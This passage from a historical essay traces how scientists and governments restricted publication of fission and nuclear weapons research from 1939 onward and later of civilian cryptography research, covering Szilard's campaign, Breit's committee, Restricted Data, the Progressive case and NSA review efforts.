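Meanwhile Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium and took it to Columbia. Radium inside a block of beryllium produces slow neutrons, so any fast neutrons from uranium beside the block had to come from fission. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected fast neutrons, and Fermi's group confirmed the result with a different experiment. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction look barely possible. German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and the next day both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal.

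Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued that the journal should not print the papers. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and he would abide by the majority. He arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski then reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi said there was no longer anything to hide. Szilard replied that the French had not said how many neutrons, which was what mattered. He also argued that if the Americans did not publish, Joliot would have to agree to withhold his results, because otherwise they could read his work without him seeing theirs. That would work only if nobody else published. Fermi and Szilard could not agree, so they left the decision to George Pegram, who headed the physics department.

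While Pegram hesitated, Szilard's friends tried to build an international agreement. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee who knew Halban well, sent him a telegram for Joliot proposing a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt secured their claim to a discovery. The journals would hold the papers until they were certain to do no harm. Meanwhile, authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The plan fixed the most obvious defect of the 1935 proposal, which had given discoverers no credit, and otherwise left it the same.

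The plan quickly won support, but it still needed Joliot's agreement. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and Cockcroft backed it, and Blackett cabled on 3 April that *Nature* and the Royal Society would probably cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he agreed to the plan. So did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington that had also seen neutrons from uranium, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly every important American physics paper.

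### Why Joliot refused

Joliot's group cabled on about 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press in February about the neutrons that Richard Roberts and his colleagues had seen at the Carnegie Institution. Szilard answered that these neutrons emerged some seconds after fission and were harmless, and that Roberts's group had now promised to cooperate. He asked again whether the French would wait. Joliot replied, "My opinion is to publish now."

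Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, gives the early publication of work like Roberts's as the apparent reason for the French refusal. Weart found several other reasons in the recollections of the French. People may remember a decision like this one more favorably than it deserves, but most of the reasons can be checked against what was known in April 1939.

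- *Principle.* Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. Yet on 19 April he wrote to Szilard that he agreed with the principle of an agreement, and French physicists withheld their work on fission once war began in September. His principles made him reluctant, but they were not absolute.
- *Rivalry.* The French feared that others would publish first. Fermi's letter had encouraged them to think that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, when in fact only Columbia had done a similar experiment, and Columbia was offering to wait. Weisskopf's plan protected their claim in the journals but not in the newspapers. Science Service had just described their discovery, wrongly, as a confirmation of the Carnegie result.
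- *Funding.* They wanted to develop nuclear power and expected to need published discoveries to get the money. Weisskopf offered nothing to replace them. Szilard later recognised the problem, and suggested to American officials a special fund to compensate young physicists who gave up publishing.
- *Doubt that others would comply.* As far as the French knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made it more plausible. They underestimated its support. But Joliot's condition, in his letter of 19 April, was that every laboratory capable of working on the question should join. Taken literally, that included the German laboratories from which the plan was meant to keep the results.
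- *Doubt that copies would stay out of Germany.* Bohr and Fermi shared this doubt, and it was stronger than any of them could have known. By the end of June 1940 Germany had occupied Denmark and defeated France, two of the four countries where laboratories would have held the manuscripts.

The French, like Bohr and Fermi, thought that a bomb was many years away if it was possible at all. They were right about the only kind anyone then imagined, which would have used many tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb.

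Most of their reasons were sensible given what they knew. The weakest was the claim that it was too late. Newspapers had explained that fission might release energy on a large scale, as Joliot pointed out to Szilard. But nobody had published the number of neutrons released per fission when Joliot's group sent *Nature* an estimate of between three and four on 7 April. The estimate was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was.

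Pegram decided in favour of publication, partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois and found that a physicist there, Maurice Goldhaber, knew about the Columbia results. He took this as proof that the results had leaked. In fact Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence, and Goldhaber had kept quiet until he spoke to Rabi, who was part of the Columbia group. Pegram also did not know how many people had already agreed to Szilard's plan, and neither did Joliot, because the organisers worked by private letter and word of mouth.

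The campaign delayed Szilard and Zinn's paper by two weeks. It appeared in the *Physical Review* on 15 April, but the journal had scheduled it for 1 April, according to a card from its publications manager in Szilard's correspondence with Tate and Mitchell.

*Nature* printed the French estimate on 22 April, and physicists in several countries went to their governments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. Weart thinks the news may also have helped start Soviet research. Publication therefore alerted both sides. Under Weisskopf's plan, the British would have received the same figures privately, which could have warned Germany's opponents without warning Germany, at least while the manuscripts stayed secret.

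Szilard did not treat the refusal as final. In July he told Joliot that nobody had yet raised "the really dangerous questions" and that a later halt might serve as a second line of defence.

### How physicists stopped publishing in 1940

War broke out in September 1939, and scientists in France, Germany and Britain soon stopped publishing on fission. Americans kept publishing, although Szilard had helped prompt the government to create a committee on uranium, under Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards. He hoped the committee would deal with secrecy.

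Szilard then used one of his own papers to put pressure on the government. By February 1940 he had calculated that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, helped by measurements that Joliot's group had published the previous autumn. He sent the paper to the *Physical Review* and asked Tate not to print it yet. In *The Intellectual Migration* he says he intended to publish unless the government asked him not to and was willing to act on the research. Albert Einstein supported him with a letter, which reached President Roosevelt, saying that the paper would appear unless someone held it up. Szilard's motives for secrecy were no longer purely protective, since he was now threatening to publish so that the government would take his research seriously.

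When the uranium committee met on 27 April, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary. The government did make one specific request, through Briggs, that Szilard delay his paper. Szilard told Tate about the request on 23 May and warned that similar papers would soon arrive and raise "questions of principle".

On 27 May 1940 Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, sent Leo Szilard a draft for the *Physical Review*, enclosed with his *Letter to Leo Szilard* (1940). Turner had worked out that the uranium-238 in a reactor should turn by steps into plutonium, then undiscovered, and he predicted that the new element would undergo fission. He had in effect described the easiest way to make material for a bomb, though he did not realise it. A bomb builder could separate plutonium from uranium chemically, because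 it is a different element, whereas uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort was under way, and persuaded Turner to ask for a delay in publication.

But on 15 June, the day after German troops entered Paris, the *Physical Review* published the first step of Turner's process. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, reported that they had bombarded uranium with neutrons and made element 93, now called neptunium. Neptunium decays into plutonium. McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and hadn't connected their work with fission. Scientists who had made the connection, some of them in Britain, protested.

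Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had known Szilard for years and had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth records that Breit proposed a censorship committee in April 1940, at a meeting of the Academy's research council. The council set up a Reference Committee for all fields of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. According to Weart, he began writing to journal editors on his own initiative around the start of June.

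When an editor doubted whether to publish a paper on fission, he sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it by post to the other members of the subcommittee. They decided whether the journal could print it, and Breit told the editor. They approved harmless papers. Breit offered to send the rest to a limited number of researchers and expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Weart says that physicists ran the system with no government participation, but Smyth lists Briggs as a member, so the government had at least some say in it.

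Within a few weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission. TIME later noted that the *Physical Review* had so little non-secret research to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. War work also contributed to the decline. Smyth explains that it soon absorbed most American physicists and left few papers to review. The decline was visible abroad, and a Soviet physicist later drew conclusions from it.

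### What had changed

The evidence was better in 1940, when Szilard had his reactor calculation and Turner had predicted plutonium, but it did not persuade Fermi, who knew as much about chain reactions as anyone. That spring he measured how weakly graphite absorbs neutrons, a value that German physicists later got wrong. When Szilard suggested keeping the value secret, Fermi lost his temper. He withheld it only after Pegram, who had allowed publication the year before, asked him to.

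The war did more to change minds. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory where McMillan worked, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but felt that Americans were now "essentially on a war basis". But the war was not enough by itself, since American journals went on publishing fission research for nine months after the invasion of Poland. British physicists had been willing to restrict their own publications in April 1939, before the war began.

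The war also made the agreement easier to reach by reducing the number of people who had to join it. In 1939 the plan needed the cooperation of laboratories and journals in at least four countries, and Joliot's refusal in Paris was enough to end it. By June 1940 the French, British and Germans had stopped publishing. An American who held back a paper no longer had to worry that Joliot would publish the same result first. Soviet physicists could still publish, but otherwise an agreement within the United States was nearly enough.

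Who delivered the message also mattered. Joliot had heard from refugees with little standing, while Breit could write to editors on behalf of the Academy's research council. Szilard was more persuasive when he sounded official, as he did with Turner. Mostly, though, he found better-placed people to carry the message, among them Pegram, Breit and the chemist Harold Urey.

Breit added a committee of experts who read papers before publication and told editors what to do. He had no penalties to enforce its decisions, and an editor, Tate, had already cooperated in the 1939 plan. Before that committee existed, secrecy had depended on each author recognising a danger. Turner was uncertain and asked Szilard, but McMillan and Abelson saw no connection between their work and fission, so they had no reason to ask anyone. A reader on Breit's committee could have spotted the connection.

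So much changed at once that nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed. The best explanation is that the war made physicists willing to accept restrictions and removed most of the foreign competition, and that Breit's committee then set up a working system of restrictions. The committee would probably have failed in April 1939, when Joliot could still publish in *Nature*.

According to Wellerstein, control over publication then passed gradually from individual physicists censoring themselves to the journals, then to civilian officials, and by 1943 to the military. The people who set up these arrangements expected them to be temporary.

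### Publishing the papers in 1946

The authors who waited eventually got credit. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces letters in which Tate and two other physicists discussed releasing the papers. In March 1946 Tate had 18 ready to print, including two from early 1941 in which Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues reported the discovery of plutonium. McMillan, whose paper on element 93 had caused the protest, co-wrote one of the two. Both papers appeared in the April 1946 issue, and Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Weisskopf's idea of registering papers and delaying their publication had therefore worked, at least for them.

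Nobody seemed to want to make the final decision. Tate offered Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, the chance to stop the papers. Condon thought that further delay would harm research, but because of the "spy scare hysteria" he suggested asking Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman replied that a paper belonged to its author, and that neither the author nor the editor had a legal duty to consult anyone. He still advised Tate to consult the Army officer in charge of declassification, because of the Espionage Act.

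Szilard had more trouble with his reactor paper. He told Tate that an author should not have to judge whether his own work endangered national defence. Then he read the official declassification guide, which was itself secret, and concluded that nothing in the paper needed to stay secret. The *Physical Review* was willing to print it, but in August Szilard reported that the Army had asked him not to publish for the time being, for reasons he did not understand, including objections from the Patent Office. He had withheld the paper voluntarily in 1940, before the government began paying for uranium research, but now he needed the Army's agreement to release it. On 1 August, President Truman had signed the Atomic Energy Act, which gave secrecy about atomic weapons the force of law.

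## Classification by the state: nuclear research after 1945

The American government began deciding what physicists could say about the bomb before Congress passed any law on the subject. In March 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American war research, wrote to each other about a public account of the project. Henry DeWolf Smyth, who chaired the physics department at Princeton, wrote most of it in early 1945, and the government released it three days after the bombing of Nagasaki that August. Wellerstein (2017) writes in *The Smyth Report* that he knows of no other secret weapon whose makers published a concise history of it within days of its first use.

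Bush and Conant wanted the public to know enough about atomic energy to make decisions about it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted the roughly 500,000 people who had worked on it to know exactly what they could discuss, because he expected its secrets to leak out piece by piece otherwise. His foreword to the Smyth Report told them that they could talk about anything in the report but should treat everything else as secret, or risk prosecution under the Espionage Act.

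In the spring of 1945 Groves, Smyth and Richard Tolman wrote the first declassification rules for the bomb, to decide what the Smyth Report could contain. A fact could go in if it was already known, was fairly obvious, or had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Basic physics met these tests more easily than chemistry or engineering, so the report barely mentions the chemistry of plutonium. Breit's committee had withheld basic physics five years earlier because a rival could then have learned from a single measurement which route to take, but by 1945 the more valuable secrets were about production.

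Opponents argued that the report gave away too much and would help the Soviet Union, and the British agreed to it only under pressure. Scientists had proposed and written the report, but they no longer decided whether to publish it. Smyth later recalled that President Truman made the final decision, on the advice of Groves, Bush and the Secretary of War, among others.

Senior Manhattan Project scientists designed the procedure for releasing wartime research that did not need to stay secret. In November 1945 they proposed that authors send their wartime papers to a Declassification Office, which would pass them to expert reviewers with written guides to what was secret. In a February 1946 statement quoted by APS News, seven of these scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, wrote that the Army wanted to release useful results where it safely could, and that nearly everyone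 would agree there was much to disclose.

### Restricted Data

Congress was less willing to leave research open. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. According to Quist's history of the American system, *Security Classification of Information*, legislators found it hard to separate the two. Early in 1946 they also learned that Soviet spies had been seeking atomic information in the United States and Canada. The final law covered both basic science and technical information.

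In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress created a category called *Restricted Data*. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that a new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

Information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Restricted Data, however, is secret from the moment anyone produces it, and officials decide only whether to release it. Specialists call such information "born classified". The definition makes no exception for private work. Quist points out that a scientist without a security clearance could produce Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

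Anyone who disclosed such data with reason to believe it would be used against the United States, or to another country's advantage, faced up to ten years in prison. Someone who meant to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if the jury recommended it.

Five commissioners, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent, had the power to release information. The armed services could object to a decision about weapons information and take the dispute to the President. A committee of nine civilians advised on science but had no vote. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), Wellerstein estimated that only about three people drafted the Restricted Data clause, and that the whole classification system rested on guidelines from about seven.

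Many scientists from the bomb project had lobbied against secrecy while Congress debated. The founders of what became the Federation of American Scientists said that there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet physicists could discover the same facts of nature. They argued that secrecy might slow another country slightly but would greatly harm American science. In the terms used earlier, they thought *L* was small and *B* was large.

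### The Pennsylvania seminars

Nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to show that any physicist could work out how the bomb worked from public sources. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, tells their story from the official files. They had worked on radar during the war and had no connection with the bomb, so they had signed no promise of secrecy. In the autumn of 1945 they gave one another seminars on how the bomb worked, using prewar papers and the Smyth Report. They deliberately had each subject presented by someone who was not an expert in it. By early 1946 they had turned their notes into a book manuscript, whose introduction said that any physicist in any country could have done the same.

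Their publisher's reviewers thought parts of the manuscript were probably secret. The group held a press conference to denounce censorship, then agreed to send the manuscript to the War Department. It was the first work from outside the project that the Declassification Office had considered.

One chapter included a passage on bomb design that was still secret. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, saw that asking the authors to delete specific sentences would tell them which of their guesses were right. He urged the War Department to say only that the manuscript involved no project work. Groves insisted on removing the passage. In July 1946 the head of the Declassification Office travelled to Philadelphia and accused the group of having seen secret reports. William Stephens, its leader, replied that one suspicious figure came from the *New York Times* and one suspicious word from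 the dictionary.

The authors had submitted voluntarily, and no law yet clearly applied to them. But the office told them it would write to their publisher to object unless they cut the passage. They agreed, on condition that Groves state in writing that he did not suspect them of anything improper. He declined, saying he knew too little about the matter.

The new Commission inherited the case in January 1947 and worried about the 30 or 40 copies of the original already in circulation. An FBI agent asked Stephens to list from memory who had them. In February 1948 the Commission refused to approve the book as it stood. The book came out late that year, with the chapter ending abruptly before any specifics of design. Hardly anyone noticed, and most of it was already known by then.

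The manuscript showed that outsiders could work out some of what officials were protecting, starting from the government's own report. It was weaker evidence that the secrecy was useless, because its writers could not check their guesses until officials objected and never had to turn an idea into a weapon. William Parsons, a naval officer who had flown on the Hiroshima mission, also suspected that they had tested their ideas on former Los Alamos physicists. The government declassified the idea in 1951, after Soviet scientists had mastered it, because prosecutors needed it as evidence in the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

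### What Congress loosened in 1954

Congress replaced the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 with a new law in 1954. By then the United States had exploded a hydrogen bomb and the technology had become far more dangerous, but the new law made information easier to release. American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations and needed data that the Atomic Energy Commission held. President Eisenhower had also proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with other countries in his Atoms for Peace plan of December 1953.

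Quist finds that the definition of Restricted Data hardly changed between the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954. Information was still "born classified", meaning that it was secret from the moment it was created. But the Atomic Energy Commission could now release anything that posed no "undue risk" to national security, whereas the 1946 Act had ruled out any adverse effect. The 1954 Act also required the Commission to keep reviewing its classified information, and added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for sharing information. From 1955 companies could apply for permits to use secret data on civilian reactors.

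In 1946 Congress assumed that helping a country build reactors meant helping it build bombs. In 1954 it accepted that risk and relied on safeguards to keep the reactors in peaceful use. Although the danger had grown, Congress gave more weight to the benefit of sharing, which had also grown.

The Commission held the power to declassify until the mid-1970s. After 1977 the Secretary of Energy held that power, and later delegated it. The Defense Department has to agree before information about the military use of weapons is declassified, and the President settles disputes. Since 1998 only the secretary or deputy secretary has been able to declare privately produced information Restricted Data. The secretary first did so in June 2001, for work on enriching uranium with lasers, the technique that Bostrom thought the world could do without.

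How long declassification takes depends largely on whether anyone requests it. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that officials have reviewed only a small fraction of classified records. Some documents stay secret because a classification guide requires it, and others because no one has reviewed them yet.

### The *Progressive* case

For three decades almost everyone cooperated when the Commission asked them not to publish or pursue research. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on uranium centrifuges at the Commission's request. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which opposed secrecy, chose not to publish on the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

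According to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates by interviewing weapons scientists and reading encyclopedia articles. He wanted to show that the secrecy around the bomb was an illusion and kept citizens out of decisions about it. In February 1979 his magazine, *The Progressive*, sent his article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the facts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), officials replied that parts were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

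Government lawyers argued that officials could censor even information from public sources if combining it would cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Bethe, whose own article the Commission had cut in 1950, testified for the government that the main concepts did not appear in the public literature. The magazine answered that any diligent reader could find them there, and that the First Amendment forbade the government to stop publication based on conjecture.

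Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction on 26 March. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, because that takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He noted that only five countries had the weapon, some 26 years after the first American test. He reasoned that a later court could correct the error if he wrongly silenced the magazine, whereas wrongly allowing publication might result in nuclear war. He also found "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear policy.

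This reasoning would justify suppressing almost anything with a small chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and it depends on the injunction working. If other people can publish the same material, the court restricts the press without preventing anything. A lawyer also objected in the New York Law Journal that the Act made it a crime to "communicate" Restricted Data, and that national security laws usually distinguish communicating from publishing.

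Even the Federation of American Scientists, whose founders had denied that there was a secret, urged the magazine to consider the harm its article might do. At the Federation's suggestion, the judge offered to appoint a panel of mediators, but the editors would not compromise, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (The Press, 1979).

The injunction then began to fail. The magazine's lawyers showed that the government had mistakenly declassified two laboratory reports containing the same concepts and left them on open library shelves at Los Alamos for several years. In June Warren ruled that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, though he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory sent a senator a letter listing published sources for the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter,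 and seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

On 16 September a newspaper in Madison printed another letter to a senator, in which the computer programmer Charles Hansen explained the concepts himself. The Justice Department dropped the case the next day. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* quotes the editor's estimate that the magazine had spent $150,000 on lawyers by then, with more bills to come. The magazine published the article in November.

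The government had delayed Morland by about six months and given others a reason to look for the same secret. Because it withdrew its case, the appeals court never ruled whether information produced by a private citizen can be born classified. Wellerstein thinks the case exposed the weak legal basis of Restricted Data. The government has never won a final judgment against anyone who refused to comply in this way, and the system has relied on people agreeing when officials ask.

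### Slower proliferation and its price

The best argument for the regime, as Wellerstein put it to D'Agostino, is that secrecy adds time and expense to another country's weapons programme and so gives diplomats a chance to stop it. He does not find this unreasonable, but says that evidence for it is hard to find. When countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, success or failure has usually depended on politics, money, treaties or sabotage, and seldom on what they could read. Even with stolen information from the spy Klaus Fuchs, which they used to check and coordinate their own work, Soviet scientists still had to build the factories. The fact that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb by 1979 is therefore weak evidence that secrecy worked.

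Overclassification follows from decisions that each look sensible. An official deciding whether to release one technical fact sees a small and uncertain benefit, perhaps to some branch of physics, and a remote chance of helping a hostile state. The official also can't undo a release, but can release the fact later. So the fact stays secret, as do thousands like it. Wellerstein once received two copies of the same guide in which different officials had blacked out different parts. By comparing the copies, he could sometimes read the whole text, and most of what the officials had hidden was dull.

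He considers the effect on public debate more serious. Although much about nuclear weapons is public, citizens and even scholars assume that everything important is secret, so they leave the subject to insiders. He thinks this affected how many weapons the United States built and how it planned to use them. Judge Warren was probably right that voters can debate policy without technical details, but they are unlikely to debate it at all if they believe the whole subject is off limits.

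### Bohr's open world

Niels Bohr accepted Szilard's plan for secrecy in 1939 but later came to think that secrecy between governments was itself the danger. In *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), he published parts of the memoranda he had given American leaders since 1944. He argued that no country could be safe while others might be building weapons in secret, so preventing an arms race would require every country to open its laboratories, factories and military preparations. He thought countries with a technical lead should make the first offer, because they had valuable information to give.

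Bohr wanted openness on all sides, confirmed by international inspectors, and was not asking scientists simply to publish bomb designs. The 1946 Act barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. But Bohr thought that governments would never trust one another enough to agree on safeguards until someone had taken a decisive step towards openness.

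A country that opens up first cannot take its secrets back if the others stay closed. In 1945 Bohr expected governments to agree once they considered what refusal would mean, but by 1950 the United Nations talks on atomic energy had failed. He took this as evidence that openness had to come first, though the talks could also have failed because some governments did not want any inspectors.

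## Prior review and export licences: cryptography, 1975–2000

The Atomic Energy Act made ideas about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone had them, but no American law did the same for ideas about codes. For decades the government hardly needed one, because most advanced work on codes took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects those of the US government. In the 1970s businesses began moving money and records between computers, and university researchers started designing ciphers to protect these transfers. They held no security clearances and used no secret material, so it was unclear whether anyone could stop them from publishing.

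When Diffie and Hellman described public-key encryption in 1976, they did not know that British government cryptographers had invented it in secret some years earlier. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in *Stanford Magazine*, the agency considered their technique classified, although it accepted that they had found it without secret documents.

### The letter of 1977

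In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers, received a letter from a member named Joseph Meyer. Meyer pointed out that encryption came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which require a licence to export weapons or technical data about them. On his reading, the IEEE and its authors risked prosecution if they printed papers on encryption or presented them where foreigners might be listening. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

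Hellman was due to present new work at Cornell University that October with two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. He asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether they could go ahead. In his memo, Hellman conceded that secrecy about codes had been very useful to the Allies in the Second World War, but argued that companies now needed encryption too, and that without it computers might make police-state surveillance possible. He had tried to keep out of the NSA's way, but its staff would not tell him which topics to avoid. Naming the sensitive parts of a subject tells people where to look, a difficulty the director of Los Alamos had also faced with the Pennsylvania manuscript in 1946.

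Schwartz replied that neither the rules on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act stopped anyone from publishing unclassified research on codes. The arms-export law might cover a public talk if a court read it broadly, but a prosecution could then fail under the First Amendment. Hellman remembered being told, more bluntly, that Stanford would defend him but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if he lost. Schwartz advised the students not to speak, because the university would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills and a long case would harm a new PhD more than a tenured professor. They wanted to speak anyway but changed their minds after talking to their families. They stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers, and the government took no action.

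In May 1978 the government's own lawyers, in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, advised the President's science adviser that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint (*Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*). A prior restraint blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts presume it unlawful. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) repeated the two remedies its lawyers had proposed in 1978. The State Department would have to define more precisely when it would refuse a licence, and the government would have to go promptly to court to defend each refusal.

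The 1981 opinion also made a distinction that recurred in later disputes. The government could require a licence from a company that had contracted to help a foreign firm make weapons, because the advice was part of the deal. It could not normally require one from a speaker who, like Hellman at Cornell, had no foreign partner and merely had reason to believe that someone might take the information abroad.

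### Secrecy orders on inventions

The NSA had a second legal tool, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If the head of a defence agency thinks disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep it secret. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he explained its principles to anyone except federal agents. The Patent Office did not tell him why it had issued the order, how long it would last, or whether he could appeal, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). (Mitchel Wallerstein, a policy consultant, is not the nuclear historian Wellerstein.) Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for a voice scrambler they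 hoped to sell for about $100.

Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew them within months. Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become director of the NSA in July 1977, explained them to *Science*. Middle managers had requested the order against Davida, although the material was already in print and so could not be classified. Inman himself had approved the order on the scrambler after his reviewers disagreed. In doubtful cases, he said, the agency should "err on the side of national security".

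The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. But the Act covered only patent applicants. Inman said there would have been no question of an order if Davida had published in an academic journal, so the law mainly affected inventors who wanted to make money and did not restrict the spread of ideas.

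### The agency's case

In 1978 Inman gave the first press interview by any NSA director, and in January 1979 he made what he called an unprecedented public speech. He worried that foreign governments might learn from open research that their ciphers were weak and replace them, or adopt published ciphers that the NSA could not break. He also worried that outsiders might publish principles similar to those used in American code machines, which would help foreign codebreakers attack the machines. Wallerstein notes that such machines stay in use for a very long time. In 1982 some still in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

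Some historical cases supported his argument. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) lists successes that depended on an enemy continuing to trust a weak cipher. American codebreakers read Japanese naval messages before the Battle of Midway, and in 1972 the NSA deciphered Soviet negotiating positions during talks on missile defences. A single published paper could have ended either success by prompting the other side to change its codes.

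Inman's proposal was also narrower than the Atomic Energy Act. He said that halting outside research would be "a disservice to everyone" and wanted to restrict only a central core of information. The government would have to prove its case, perhaps before a special court, and compensate anyone who lost money. The Justice Department had said that a licensing system would be lawful under similar conditions.

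But he could not show outsiders the evidence. At a congressional hearing in 1980, he said that publications had already caused the NSA to lose intelligence, and that another committee had seen the documents. He also said that public researchers had not yet found anything the government did not know, but his staff worried about where they might be in ten years. When pressed on whether anyone could police ideas at all, he agreed that it would be extraordinarily difficult without the consent of the people being policed.

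### A reviewer with its own stake

Physicists withheld papers on fission to keep a weapon from an attacker. Encryption is a defence, but the NSA wanted to keep it from foreign governments that would use it to protect their messages from American codebreakers. Banks needed the same mathematics to protect their payments from thieves. Whether publishing a cipher helped attackers or defenders therefore depended on whose messages it protected.

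*Under the Radar* (Landau, 2014) describes the NSA's two missions as intercepting foreign communications and securing American ones. In the 1970s, the agency warned IBM that Soviet agents were listening to executives' conversations on the company's private microwave network. But the second mission mostly covered government messages, and such warnings were rare. If strong encryption spread, the NSA would lose intelligence, while most of the protection would go to companies and private citizens, who would also suffer most of the harm if it did not spread.

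An agency in that position can act in good faith and still restrict too much. Yet no other American body knew enough about codes to judge which papers were dangerous, and much of what the agency knew was secret. In *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a study for the Commerce Department, Walling, Parker and Wood (1981) wanted officials to weigh threats to intelligence against what civilian encryption contributed to the economy and to national security in a broader sense. They doubted that people would ever agree on many of the questions, partly because so many of the facts were secret.

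The NSA's interest was clearest in disputes about research funding. Pierce reports that in 1975 the NSA claimed sole authority to fund research on codes. Lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds basic research, found no basis for the claim. The NSF later agreed to send the NSA relevant proposals for comment. One came from Ronald Rivest, who used the resulting grant to develop RSA encryption with Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. The NSA's internal history says the proposal's wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

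In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF that new proposals from Adleman and Rivest would probably produce results whose publication would seriously harm national security. The NSA offered to fund the work instead. The NSF told Adleman that it would fund only the part that did not interest the NSA, and the next day Inman telephoned him to offer NSA funding for the rest. Adleman had not applied to the NSA and feared that it would classify his results, then cut off his money if he objected. He called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies".

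The NSF gave Adleman his grant that December on the condition that he report any result that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days before publishing it. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as to other experts. Rivest got his grant in September 1981, after the two sides agreed on different terms. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the White House eventually decided that both the NSF and the NSA would fund such research, so academics could still turn to a funder with no interest in breaking codes.

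### How voluntary review worked

According to the NSA's internal history, Inman first tried to get a law like the Atomic Energy Act, but the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls and Congress wanted to free American trade. He then turned to voluntary review. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

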